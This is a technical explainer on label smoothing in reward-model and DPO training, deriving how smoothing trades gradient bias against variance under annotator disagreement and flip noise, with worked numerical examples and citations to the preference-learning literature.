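# Label smoothing for noisy preference labels: bias and variance in reward-model gradients

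## What is label smoothing, and what counts as noise in a preference label?

Label smoothing is a way to train classifiers on labels that may be wrong or less certain than they look. A classifier normally learns from targets of 0 and 1. Label smoothing moves a small part of the weight from the recorded answer to the alternative, so the target becomes, say, 0.9 instead of 1. Developers of language models apply it to preference data, where a person or another model has compared two responses to the same prompt and marked one as better. The softer target makes each training step depend less on any single recorded choice, but it also shifts the steps, on average, away from those that perfect data would produce. *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) frames the question of how much to smooth as a trade-off between these two effects.

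### Reward models and the logistic loss

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for responses that people like better. Developers use that number to train a language model further, because asking a person about every output would take far too long. Nobody can write down the correct scores in advance, so the reward model has to learn from comparisons alone. This requires a rule that relates the scores of two responses to a person's choice between them.

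The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Subtract the reward of the second response from the reward of the first, and the result is the reward margin h. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first response is then

p = σ(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h)),

where σ is the logistic function. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73, and a margin of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing.

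Write the recorded choice as z, with z = 1 if the annotator preferred the first response and z = 0 if the annotator preferred the second. The logistic loss for one comparison is

loss = −z log p − (1 − z) log(1 − p).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the recorded choice. At a margin of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the first response and 1.31 if they chose the second. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the total loss over the dataset.

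Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a language model can learn from the same loss without a separate reward model. Their method goes by the initials DPO. They began with the standard goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is a high reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from a reference model (usually the language model as it stood before preference training). Solving that problem for the reward gives an expression in the language model's own probabilities: β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x under the model in training, and π_ref is the same quantity under the reference model. The prompt term is equal for both responses and cancels in the margin, which leaves

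h = β log[π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)].

Reward models and DPO use the same logistic loss; only the meaning of h differs. Results about how this loss responds to hard, smoothed or mistaken labels therefore hold for both.

### Hard and smoothed labels

The value z is a hard label. Label smoothing replaces z in the loss with α + (1 − 2α)z, where α is the smoothing level, and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. With α = 0.1, a label of 1 becomes 0.9 and a label of 0 becomes 0.1. With α = 0, the label stays hard. With α = 0.5, both labels become 0.5, which erases the annotator's choice. Huang and colleagues write the same thing as a weighted sum, in which the recorded choice has weight 1 − α and the opposite choice has weight α.

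With a hard label, the loss on a single comparison keeps falling as the margin grows. With α = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 2.2, where p = 0.9, and rises beyond it.

Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing for image recognition in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015). Researchers soon applied it to speech recognition and machine translation, according to *Learning with Retrospection* (2020). Learning from preferences developed in reinforcement learning, where Christiano and colleagues, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), replaced a hand-written reward with people's choices between short segments of an agent's behaviour. Lee, Smith and colleagues, in *B-Pref* (2021), built simulated teachers for testing such methods, including one that samples its choices from Bradley–Terry probabilities and another that gives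 the wrong answer by accident 10% of the time. In 2023 Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, wrote a note on DPO with a fixed positive smoothing level, now called conservative DPO (cDPO). Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan reproduce its loss in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) and add that Wang and colleagues used the same loss in 2024 to train a reward model.

The original label smoothing recipe spreads the moved weight evenly over all classes, including the recorded one, so published smoothing values may need converting. With two classes, a setting of 0.1 in that convention gives targets of 0.95 and 0.05, which corresponds to α = 0.05.

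### Disagreement noise and flip noise

Suppose ten careful annotators compare a brief answer and a thorough one, and seven prefer the brief one. If that split is typical of careful annotators, the true preference probability q for this pair is 0.7. But Huang and colleagues point out that each prompt appears only once or a few times in a dataset, so the label usually records one annotator's choice. That label is 1 (brief preferred) with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. This randomness is disagreement noise, and it occurs even when no annotator makes a mistake.

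If another annotator prefers the brief answer but clicks the button for the thorough one, the label has flip noise. The flip rate ε, which is below one half, is the probability that a choice is recorded in reverse. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, make a similar distinction between "mislabeled" data, in which labels are flipped at random, and "uncertain" data, in which the label is drawn with a probability that depends on the reward margin.

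The two kinds of noise have different effects on the gradient. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each model parameter increases, and training takes small steps in the opposite direction. For the logistic loss with a hard label, it equals (p − z)∇h, where ∇h is the gradient of the reward margin. The factor p − z sets the sign and size of the step, which raises the margin when the factor is negative and lowers it when the factor is positive. If the trainer knew q and used it as the target, the result would be the noise-free gradient, (p − q)∇h. Bias is the average gradient estimate minus this noise-free gradient. Variance is the mean squared distance of the estimate from its own average.

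If q = 0.7 and the model currently predicts p = 0.6, the noise-free factor is −0.1, which raises the prediction slightly. A single hard label instead gives a factor of −0.4 if the annotator chose the first response, or +0.6 if the annotator chose the second. Over many careful annotators, the average is 0.7 × (−0.4) + 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.1, the same as the noise-free factor. Disagreement noise therefore adds no bias, which is the sense in which Huang and colleagues call the hard-label gradient unbiased. It does add variance. The factor has a variance of q(1 − q) = 0.21, so its standard deviation is about 0.46 around an average of only −0.1.

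Accidental flips pull the recorded preferences toward an even split, and collecting more labels of the same quality does not correct this. Suppose 70 of 100 careful annotators prefer the first response and 30 prefer the second. If each misclicks with probability 0.1, about 7 of the 70 are recorded for the second response and about 3 of the 30 for the first, which leaves 66 against 34. The average factor becomes 0.6 − 0.66 = −0.06 instead of 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so the gradient still has the right direction but is 40% too weak.

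In general, the recorded labels average q + ε(1 − 2q), a value between q and one half. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding result for DPO, that a model that fully minimises the loss on flipped data learns this shifted probability instead of q. The error is 2ε|q − ½|, which is zero when careful annotators are evenly split and rises to ε when they are unanimous.

Much of the literature uses "noise" for both things. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, count a label as noisy whenever it contradicts the ranking of a "gold" reward model standing in for the truth. This definition also counts the labels of the three careful annotators in the minority as noise. Their experiments give a reason to ignore the difference. They trained language models with DPO on summaries and dialogues,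 and at equal noise rates random flips did about as much harm as Bradley–Terry draws. They measured performance by win rate, the share of prompts on which the gold model scores the trained model's output higher than the starting model's. But win rate does not measure whether p matches q, and flips can introduce errors in p without changing the ranking of two responses. The result therefore leaves open how far the learned probabilities were off.

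### Measured agreement and noise rates

*RE-PO* lists annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, varying expertise, and adversarial or low-effort feedback as problems that can arise in large annotation projects. Researchers usually measure how often two judgments of the same pair agree, rather than measuring any of these problems directly.

In *TaP* (2025), agreement between human annotators was close to 80% on 300 randomly chosen samples. In the more controlled setting of *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students judged responses against explicit written criteria. They still reached no consensus on some pairs, so the team discarded 15% of its samples. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.701. Discarding contested samples mostly removes pairs with q near one half, so the published data contain less disagreement noise than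 the raw judgments did.

We cannot estimate the flip rate from annotator agreement alone. Two annotators who each independently choose the first response with probability q disagree 2q(1 − q) of the time. A disagreement rate of 20% could therefore mean that nobody misclicks and q is about 0.89 for every pair, or that all annotators share the same opinion on each pair but misclick 11% of the time.

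Asking the same person twice rules out disagreement caused by differences between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same response pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% when the first verdict was "much better" and 58.6% when it was "slightly better". Close calls would produce this gap, whereas misclicks should affect strong and weak preferences about equally. But the gap could be due to chance, because there were only 46 strong and 29 weak verdicts. The measure is also strict, since a change to "about the same" counts as disagreement.

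Papers on robust training often quote a much worse figure. Liang and colleagues put preference noise at 20 to 40%, "whether the annotators are humans or LLMs", and cite seven papers. One is a study by Gao and colleagues, and the other six are the ones listed in that study's table of noise rates. The range therefore rests largely on one table, in which only one row concerns human annotators. The other rows give error rates for AI judges and trained reward models, measured against human labels.

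*Llama 2* (2023), one of the works in that table, reports that Meta's reward models predict human preferences less accurately when the two responses are similar in quality. This could happen because the reward models are poor or because human labels on similar responses are close to random. Under either explanation, we can't work out how often annotators make mistakes from the models' accuracy.

The single human row gives 19 to 37%, a range that comes from Zheng and colleagues' *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). The 58 labelers were mostly graduate students, whom Zheng and colleagues regard as experts, although Gao and colleagues attribute the figure to crowd workers. On the first turn of each conversation, two labelers agreed 81% of the time when ties were left out and 63% when ties counted as a third answer, so they disagreed 19% and 37% of the time. The upper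 figure therefore includes cases in which one person saw a tie and the other saw a winner, which a two-way label cannot express. Both figures describe disagreement between two people, and the arithmetic above applies to them. Im and Li repeat a similar claim from earlier papers, that more than 25% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogue data are noise.

Simulations by Gao and colleagues suggest how much apparent noise disagreement alone can create. One simulated annotator draws each label from the Bradley–Terry model after dividing the gold model's margin by a temperature. At a temperature of 1, the labels are plain Bradley–Terry draws with no mistakes added. On Reddit summaries, a temperature of 0.9 gave a noise rate of 20%, and 1.25 gave 25%. On Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, 0.75 gave 25% and 1.06 gave 30%. Interpolating to a temperature of 1 gives roughly 21% for the summaries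 and 29% for the dialogues. If the gold model's margins reflect how people really divide, more than a fifth of the labels in both datasets would count as noisy even with a flip rate of zero.

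## How does smoothing change the expected gradient?

If annotators never record their choices backwards, hard labels give the correct expected gradient. Smoothing biases it, except on pairs where careful annotators are evenly split. The size of the bias can be derived from the logistic loss and the chain rule.

### The gradient of one comparison

Write t for the smoothed label, so that t = α + (1 − 2α)z. The loss for one comparison is then

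loss = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p).

Its derivative with respect to the predicted probability p is

−t/p + (1 − t)/(1 − p) = (p − t) / [p(1 − p)].

The predicted probability depends in turn on the reward margin, through p = σ(h), and the slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two derivatives cancels the denominator and leaves p − t as the derivative with respect to h. The margin depends on the model's parameters, so the final step is to multiply by ∇h:

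gradient = (p − t)∇h.

When α = 0, this is the hard-label gradient (p − z)∇h. Huang and colleagues write an equivalent formula in terms of ∇p and keep the denominator p(1 − p).

If the annotator chose the first response, a hard label raises the margin with strength 1 − p. For DPO, *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) gives this strength as ½ at the start of training, when every margin is zero, and shows that it shrinks steadily as the margin grows. But it never reaches zero at a finite margin, so training on the hard label keeps raising the margin. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* argues that, in classifiers, this continued increase can cause overfitting and makes the model so confident that it adapts less easily.

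Smoothing subtracts α from the strength, which leaves 1 − p − α. This is zero when p = 1 − α, at a margin of

h = ln((1 − α)/α).

The smoothed loss is lowest at this stopping margin, which is 2.20 for α = 0.1. It is 2.94 for α = 0.05 and 4.60 for α = 0.01 (own calculation). Above this margin, training on a label that favours the first response lowers that response's margin.

In DPO, the cap still allows large changes in the relative probabilities of the two responses. The margin is β times a difference in log-probability ratios, so with β = 0.1, a margin of 2.20 corresponds to a difference of about 22. Training can therefore make the chosen response 3.5 billion times more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the reference model (own calculation). A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so small changes per token can multiply to a ratio of that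 size.

The loss itself shows the same effect. Since log σ(h) − log σ(−h) = h, the smoothed loss for a comparison that the first response won is

−log σ(h) + αh.

The first term is the ordinary hard-label loss. The second is α times the margin in favour of the recorded winner. *GRAM* (2025), which trains reward models with label smoothing, similarly splits its loss into a Bradley–Terry term and a regularisation term that penalises extreme predictions.

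### The average gradient and its bias

Since z = 1 with probability q, the smoothed label averages α + (1 − 2α)q, which equals q + α(1 − 2q). Putting this average in place of t gives

average gradient = (p − q − α(1 − 2q))∇h.

Subtracting the noise-free gradient (p − q)∇h leaves the bias:

bias = α(2q − 1)∇h.

The factor 2q − 1 is the share of annotators who prefer the first response minus the share who prefer the second. The bias from smoothing therefore grows as annotators agree more. It is zero when they are evenly split (q = ½) and reaches its full size of α∇h when they are unanimous and the factor is 1 or −1.

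The bias pulls predictions towards one half. It lowers the positive target margin when most annotators prefer the first response and raises the negative one when most prefer the second.

The bias factor does not depend on p, but the noise-free factor shrinks as the model improves. At the start of DPO training, p = ½ for every pair, and the average factor simplifies to (1 − 2α)(½ − q). With α = 0.1, every average gradient is 20% shorter and otherwise unchanged, as if the trainer had lowered the learning rate (own calculation). The bias matters more later in training, when p is close to q and the noise-free gradient is small.

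A trainer might avoid the bias by choosing α to match the real uncertainty in the labels. *Learning LLM Preference over Intra-Dialogue Pairs* (2025) proves that, for a linear classifier, soft labels give unbiased gradients if they are calibrated, meaning that 90% of the examples labelled 0.9 are positive, and likewise for every other value.

A single smoothing level can meet that condition over a dataset and still be wrong for individual pairs. Suppose annotators are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the other half. A second annotator would then agree with the recorded choice 75% of the time, so labels of 0.75 and 0.25 are calibrated over the whole dataset. But on a pair where everyone prefers the first response, the average target is 0.75 instead of 1. On an evenly split pair it is correct at 0.5, so it doesn't offset that error (own calculation). The proof takes the average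 with the input fixed, so calibration has to hold for each pair, and no fixed positive α achieves that unless every pair is an even split.

*Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling* (2024) warns that when data has several preference categories, smoothing over all of them can introduce "significant bias", especially by marking harmless responses as harmful. It instead moves weight only from the most confident labels, and only to the next most likely category. With two responses there is only one other category, so the bias cannot be limited this way.

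### Where training settles

If the model can set the margin of each pair freely, training on average stops where the average gradient is zero. That happens at

p = q + α(1 − 2q).

Huang and colleagues prove this formula in a more general form, which also covers smoothing levels that depend on the model's own prediction.

For a pair with q = 0.9 and smoothing α = 0.1, training settles at p = 0.9 − 0.08 = 0.82. The learned margin is then ln(0.82/0.18) = 1.52, almost a third smaller than the true margin of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 (own calculation).

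Along the way the average update passes through three ranges, again by own calculation:

- Below 0.82 it has the right direction but is too weak. At p = 0.6, the noise-free factor is −0.30 and the smoothed average is −0.22.
- Between 0.82 and 0.9 it points the wrong way. At p = 0.86, the noise-free factor is −0.04, which would raise the prediction, but the smoothed average is +0.04, which lowers it.
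- Above 0.9 it has the right direction again but is too strong. At p = 0.95, the noise-free factor is +0.05 and the smoothed average is +0.13.

The width of the middle range is α|2q − 1|, equal to the size of the bias factor. Collecting more labels does not narrow it, because the average smoothed label stays at 0.82 no matter how many annotators the trainer asks.

With only one label per pair, a large model may memorise the data. Its predicted probability for each pair then settles at 1 − α or α, depending on the recorded choice, and its margins reach 2.20 or −2.20 when α = 0.1. With hard labels, memorised margins would grow without limit. The resting point of 0.82 applies to a model that treats similar pairs alike and so averages over the choices of many annotators.

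### Smoothing acts like extra flipping

In the previous example, smoothing moved the target from 0.9 to 0.82. Random mistakes in 10% of the labels would have moved it to the same value. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* describes a smoothed label as the average result of random relabelling. With two responses, there is a probability 2α that the relabelling replaces the recorded choice with a fair coin toss. Half of the tosses agree with the original choice, so the label is reversed with probability α.

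Labels flipped at random with probability α average q + α(1 − 2q), by the formula for flip noise with α in place of ε. Smoothed labels have the same average, so the average loss and the average gradient are identical under smoothing and under random flipping at the same rate. Smoothing takes the average directly instead of flipping labels at random. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, make the same point for any number of classes and observe that, on this view, smoothing seems to amplify label noise.

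Now suppose the data already contain flips at rate ε and the trainer smooths at level α. A choice ends up reversed if exactly one of the two reversals happens, because a second reversal undoes the first. The total rate is

ε(1 − α) + α(1 − ε) = ε + α − 2εα.

A flip rate of ε = 0.2 and a smoothing level of α = 0.1 combine into an effective flip rate of 0.3 − 0.04 = 0.26. For a pair with a true preference probability of q = 0.9, the true margin is 2.20. Flips alone lower the probability at which the expected gradient is zero to 0.74, and the margin to 1.05. Smoothing lowers them further, to 0.69 and 0.81 (own calculation). When ε and α are both between 0 and one half, the effective rate is always larger than ε, so positive smoothing adds to the bias that flips cause, and only a negative smoothing level could reduce it.

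In *To Smooth or Not?*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021) derive this total rate differently. They show that the average loss on flipped and smoothed labels equals the loss on clean labels plus a penalty on confidence. If the two directions of error are equally common and clean data would need no smoothing, the penalty is (ε + α − 2εα) times the average margin in favour of the clean label, where α is half their smoothing rate r. This is the same margin penalty as in the single-comparison loss, but larger because the flips add to it. They say that smoothing noisy labels tends to "oversmooth" the estimated probabilities.

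This may seem odd, because developers often present conservative DPO as an allowance for mistaken labels. Chowdhury and colleagues show how that reading arises by starting from a model of the recorded choice that includes flips. When the first response is the recorded winner, this model gives the loss −log[(1 − ε)σ(h) + εσ(−h)]. Jensen's inequality then gives the conservative DPO loss as an upper bound, but the bound has its minimum in a different place. With q = 0.9 and 20% flips, the average of the loss that models the flips is lowest at p = 0.9, whereas the average conservative DPO loss with α = 0.2 is lowest at p = 0.64 (own calculation).

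### What a fixed smoothing level preserves

The resting point equals α + (1 − 2α)q. For any fixed α below one half, this rises with q and equals ½ when q = ½, so the model still predicts the response that most careful annotators prefer, and a pair with a larger q still gets a larger p. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, use the corresponding formula for flips to prove that a fully flexible model keeps the correct sign under random flips. Lukasik and colleagues similarly conclude that the most likely class keeps the highest predicted probability when a classifier is trained with smoothing.

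Their experiments also show that smoothing can raise accuracy while making predicted probabilities worse. They replaced 20% of the training labels in the image dataset CIFAR-100 with random ones and trained networks with and without smoothing. Smoothing raised accuracy on clean test images. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.111 without smoothing, 0.108 with smoothing set to 0.1, and 0.156 at 0.2. The small improvement at 0.1 shows that smoothing does not always make probabilities worse in practice, since a network trained on hard labels may already be overconfident.

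Smoothing preserves the order of the two responses only because it treats them alike, and recording errors may not. For example, if annotators using a particular interface misrecord a preference for the first response 20% of the time but never misrecord a preference for the second, a true probability of 0.6 for the first response becomes 0.48, and the recorded majority favors the wrong response. Smoothing at 0.1 raises the probability only to 0.484, so the order is still wrong (own calculation).

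Smoothing can also harm limited models, such as linear models, whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Long and Servedio (2010), discussed by van Rooyen and colleagues, found data that a linear model can classify perfectly. When labels in that data are flipped at random, a linear model that minimises a loss such as the logistic loss does no better than guessing. Smoothing has the same average loss as flipping, so it can cause this failure even when every label is correct.

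A small example modelled on theirs shows how (own calculation). The reward margin is a weighted sum of two feature differences, and everyone prefers the first response in four comparisons:

| Comparison | Feature differences | Margin after training with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 0 | 2.45 |
| B | 0.02 and 0.1 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.02 and −0.02 | −0.14 |
| D | 0.02 and −0.02 | −0.14 |

With hard labels the first weight can grow without limit, which eventually gives all four comparisons a positive margin. With smoothing, the first weight stops at about 2.45, because a larger value would push comparison A's margin too far past its stopping point. The second weight rises to about 9.3 to fit comparison B, and the model gets C and D wrong.

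When developers retrain the whole network, the reward model is much more flexible than the one in this example. The example is more relevant when they train only a final linear layer on fixed features, and even then the failure requires an unfavourable combination of comparisons.

### Reward margins shrink unevenly

Keeping the order of probabilities is enough for choosing the better of two responses, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of reward differences. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that label flips alter the log-odds of a preference, which are the reward margin in the Bradley–Terry model. Smoothing also alters them. The table gives the effect at α = 0.1 for a model that fits each pair freely (own calculation).

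| True margin | True probability q | Learned probability p | Learned margin | Share of margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.598 | 0.40 | 79% |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.685 | 0.78 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.805 | 1.42 | 71% |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.886 | 2.05 | 51% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.8997 | 2.19 | 27% |

When the true margin is close to zero, the learned margin is about 1 − 2α times as large, so a slightly better response keeps most of its advantage. Large margins shrink far more because the learned margin cannot exceed the stopping margin of 2.20, so an overwhelmingly better response looks only moderately better.

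Because smoothing shrinks margins unevenly, the target margins no longer add up as differences between rewards must. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The margins of A over B and B over C are each 1, and they sum to A's margin of 2 over C. After smoothing at α = 0.1, the targets are about 0.78, 0.78 and 1.42. The first two sum to about 1.55 (before rounding) rather than 1.42, so no single set of rewards can match all three.

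A reward model gives each response one number, so the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C. The smoothed targets don't add up this way, so the fitted margins are a compromise when the dataset contains all three comparisons. If it contains them equally often, the best fit has margins of about 0.74 for A over B, 0.74 for B over C and 1.47 for A over C (own calculation). If it contains only A against B and B against C, the margin of A over C is 1.55. If it contains only A against C, that margin is 1.42. With accurate hard labels and enough data, all three datasets would give the correct margin of 2. Under smoothing, the learned rewards depend on which pairs the developers collected.

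The difference grows with the length of the chain. If ten steps each had a true margin of 1, the total margin would be about 7.8 if annotators compared only neighbouring responses, but at most 2.20 if they compared the two ends directly.

Developers can undo part of the compression when they use the rewards. In the standard objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback, only the reward divided by the penalty strength β affects the best policy. If α = 0.1 shrinks small margins to 80% of their true size, the developer can restore them by lowering β by 20%. The same adjustment raises a learned margin of 2.05 to only 2.56, when the true value is 4 (own calculation). Lowering β enough to restore that margin would exaggerate the small ones.

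## Why does smoothing reduce the variance of the gradient?

Smoothing biases the average gradient, which compresses reward margins, but it also makes each gradient depend less on which answer one annotator happened to give. Comparing the updates that the annotator's two possible answers would produce shows how large this reduction is.

### The gap between two possible updates

Take one pair of responses and one state of the model, so that only the recorded choice z is random. The smoothed gradient (p − t)∇h then has two possible values. It equals (p − 1 + α)∇h if the annotator chose the first response and (p − α)∇h if the annotator chose the second. The gap between them is (1 − 2α)∇h. A quantity that takes one of two values with probabilities q and 1 − q has a variance of q(1 − q) times the squared gap, so

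label variance = (1 − 2α)² q(1 − q)‖∇h‖²,

where ‖∇h‖ is the length of the vector ∇h. The prediction p shifts both updates by the same amount and drops out.

The table shows the factor multiplying ∇h for a pair with q = 0.75 when the model predicts p = 0.6 (own calculation).

| Smoothing level α | Factor if the first response won | Factor if the second won | Average factor | Variance of the factor |
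|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | +0.60 | −0.15 | 0.1875 |
| 0.1 | −0.30 | +0.50 | −0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | −0.15 | +0.35 | −0.025 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |

A smoothing level of α = 0.1 removes 36% of the variance, and α = 0.25 removes 75%. But smoothing also shrinks the average factor. In this example, α = 0.1 reduces the average by a third and the standard deviation by only a fifth, so the noise is smaller in absolute terms but larger relative to the average update.

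At the start of DPO training, smoothing acts like a lower learning rate, so it shrinks the gradient's standard deviation by the same proportion as its average.

Smoothing at level α gives the same average gradient as flipping labels at random with probability α, but with lower variance. For q = 0.75 and α = 0.1, flipping moves the recorded preference to 0.7 and raises the variance of the factor from 0.1875 to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while smoothing lowers it to 0.12. The difference of 0.09 equals α(1 − α), the variance of the random flips, which smoothing averages out (own calculation).

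Real flips in the data raise the variance for the same reason. If q = 0.9 and annotators misrecord 20% of their choices, the recorded preference probability is 0.74 and the hard-label variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Smoothing then multiplies this larger variance by (1 − 2α)².

### Zero variance with a non-zero gradient

The smoothed gradient can also be written as a sum of two parts:

(p − t)∇h = (1 − 2α)(p − z)∇h + 2α(p − ½)∇h.

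The first part is the ordinary hard-label gradient, which contains all the randomness. The second part pulls the prediction towards one half and does not depend on the label. Raising α moves weight from the first part to the second.

At α = 0.5, only the pull towards one half remains. Huang and colleagues note that the gradient estimate then has zero variance, but this does not mean that the gradient itself is zero. In the table, the factor at α = 0.5 is +0.10 whichever response won, which lowers a prediction of 0.6 that should rise to 0.75.

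When α = 0.5, the gradient is zero only for pairs where the model already predicts one half. DPO starts with that prediction for every pair, so the policy never moves away from the reference model. A reward model that has already learned something would lose it, because training would push every margin back to zero.

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained two small reward models, built on Llama and Gemma language models, only on comparisons labelled as ties, with a target of 0.5 for every pair. Both ended with a test loss of 0.6931, or ln 2, which is the loss of a model that predicts one half for every pair. On held-out comparisons from the same dataset, they picked the better response 34% and 48% of the time, whereas models whose training data included decided comparisons did so 92 to 95% of the time.

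### Variance from labels and variance from pairs

So far the pair has been fixed. In training, the pair is also a random draw from the dataset, and different pairs call for different updates even when nobody disagrees about any of them. The law of total variance separates the two sources:

total variance = average over pairs of (1 − 2α)² q(1 − q)‖∇h‖² + variance across pairs of (p − q − α(1 − 2q))∇h.

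The first term is the label variance, which any smoothing level between 0 and ½ reduces unless all labelers agree on every pair. The second term is the pair variance, which measures how much the average gradient differs between pairs. Smoothing shifts each pair's average gradient by the bias it introduces for that pair, and these shifts can bring the averages closer together or push them apart.

Suppose, for simplicity, that q = 0.75 for every pair, that every ∇h has length 1, and that these vectors point in unrelated directions and average to zero. At the start of DPO training, the label variance is 0.1875 and the pair variance is 0.0625, for a total of 0.25. Smoothing at α = 0.1 reduces both by 36%, so the total falls to 0.16 (own calculation).

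Once the model has learned the right probabilities, p = q and the average hard-label gradient of every pair is zero, so the pair variance is also zero. Smoothing adds a bias of α(2q − 1)∇h, which points in a different direction for each pair, so the pair variance rises to 0.0025. This increase is much smaller than the fall in label variance from 0.1875 to 0.12.

When annotators are nearly unanimous, smoothing can increase the total variance. For q = 0.99, the label variance falls from 0.0099 to 0.0063, but the pair variance rises from zero to 0.0096, so the total rises by about 60%. Under these assumptions, the total rises whenever α is greater than 4q(1 − q), which for α = 0.1 means agreement above about 97.4% (own calculation). Smoothing therefore steadies training most on contested comparisons, and late in training it can make the gradient noisier on comparisons that nearly everyone would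 judge alike.

### From gradients to trained models

A standard bound on stochastic gradient descent, the method of taking small steps along noisy gradients, shows how variance affects the result of training. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, adapt it to preference training. If the bias never exceeds B in length and the variance never exceeds V, the bound on the average squared length of the true gradient contains a term that shrinks as training continues and an error floor of

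B² + ηLV.

η is the step size, and L limits how quickly the gradient can change from one point to another. The theorem requires ηL to be at most 1, so variance never has more weight than squared bias in the bound, and it has much less when the steps are small. Smaller steps reduce the variance term but slow progress, and they don't change the bias term. Because this is an upper bound, actual training may do better.

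Huang and colleagues tested the effect of smoothing in logistic regression on simulated data, where they knew the true probabilities. They used these probabilities to set each example's smoothing level under two rules, one of which always smooths at least as heavily as the other. Across repeated samples of training data, test loss varied less under the heavier rule but was higher on average.

In earlier work on image classification, Wei and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, using nine smoothing rates and five training runs for each. They measured the bias and variance of the networks' predictions, not of their gradients. They defined bias as the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the correct label and the average prediction over runs. They defined variance as the average KL divergence between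 that average prediction and each run's prediction.

As the smoothing rate rose, variance generally fell and bias rose. At a rate of 0.9, which corresponds to α = 0.45 with two classes, the variance was close to zero. With ten classes, this rate gives the recorded class a target of 0.19 and every other class 0.09. Networks trained towards such flat targets make similar predictions because the targets leave little room for their predictions to differ.

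The pattern resembles the one in the gradient formula, but the cause is probably different. Most CIFAR-10 images show an obvious object and the labels in this experiment were clean, so q(1 − q) was close to zero and smoothing had little label variance to remove. Prediction variance can also move in the opposite direction from gradient variance. Wei and colleagues found very low prediction variance with negative smoothing, although α = −0.1 raises the label variance of the gradient by 44%.

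### Randomness from sampled reasoning

Some language models write out a long reasoning trace of intermediate steps before they answer, which adds a source of variance that label smoothing does not address. Applying DPO to the final answers alone would require summing each answer's probability over every trace that could lead to it. There are too many traces to do this, so trainers use one sampled trace per answer. The margin h, the prediction p and the vector ∇h therefore depend on which traces were sampled. Smoothing changes only the target t, so even at α = 0.5, where the label has no influence, the gradient (p − ½)∇h still varies with the sampled traces.

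Zhu and colleagues measured this randomness by sampling five responses per question from three DeepSeek reasoning models, with and without traces. Traces raised the variance of the response's log-probability by a factor of 10.17 in a model with 7 billion parameters, 3.68 in one with 1.5 billion, and only 1.23 in a newer one with 8 billion. The gradient depends on these log-probabilities, but its variance may have grown by a different factor.

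The remedy, Bias–Variance Optimized Preference Optimization (BVPO), has the same structure as the two-part formula for smoothing. It weights the gradient from sampled traces by w and a gradient computed with an empty trace by 1 − w. The empty-trace gradient does not vary with trace sampling, so the variance due to traces falls to w² times its original value. This again introduces bias, because the empty-trace gradient leaves out the reasoning.

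On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, BVPO beat the best competing method by 7.8 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 2.2 for the 1.5-billion model and 1.5 for the 8-billion model, all with reasoning switched on. Models with higher measured trace variance gained more, as we would expect if reducing variance caused the gains. But BVPO also trains on a second set of comparisons, generated without traces, which could account for part of the improvement, and three models are too few to separate the two explanations.

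### Labels that carry more information

A smoothed label contains no more information than the hard label it came from. Every recorded win gets the same target, whether the annotator found the choice obvious or was almost guessing. Smoothing can therefore reduce variance only by weakening all labels equally, which causes the bias.

Using more annotators per pair reduces variance without that bias. If k careful annotators judge the same pair independently and the trainer uses the share who prefer the first response as the target, the target still averages q, and its variance is q(1 − q)/k. Smoothing at level α reduces label variance as much as 1/(1 − 2α)² annotators would. For example, when q = 0.75, smoothing at a level of 0.25 and averaging four annotators both give a variance of 0.047, but smoothing also shifts the average factor by 0.125, half the distance from q to one half (own calculation).

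With a budget for four judgments, a trainer can cut the label variance to a quarter either by collecting all four on one pair or by collecting one on each of four pairs and averaging the gradients. The second option also cuts the pair variance to a quarter, so it can be a better use of the money. Repeated judgments make more sense when suitable pairs are scarce.

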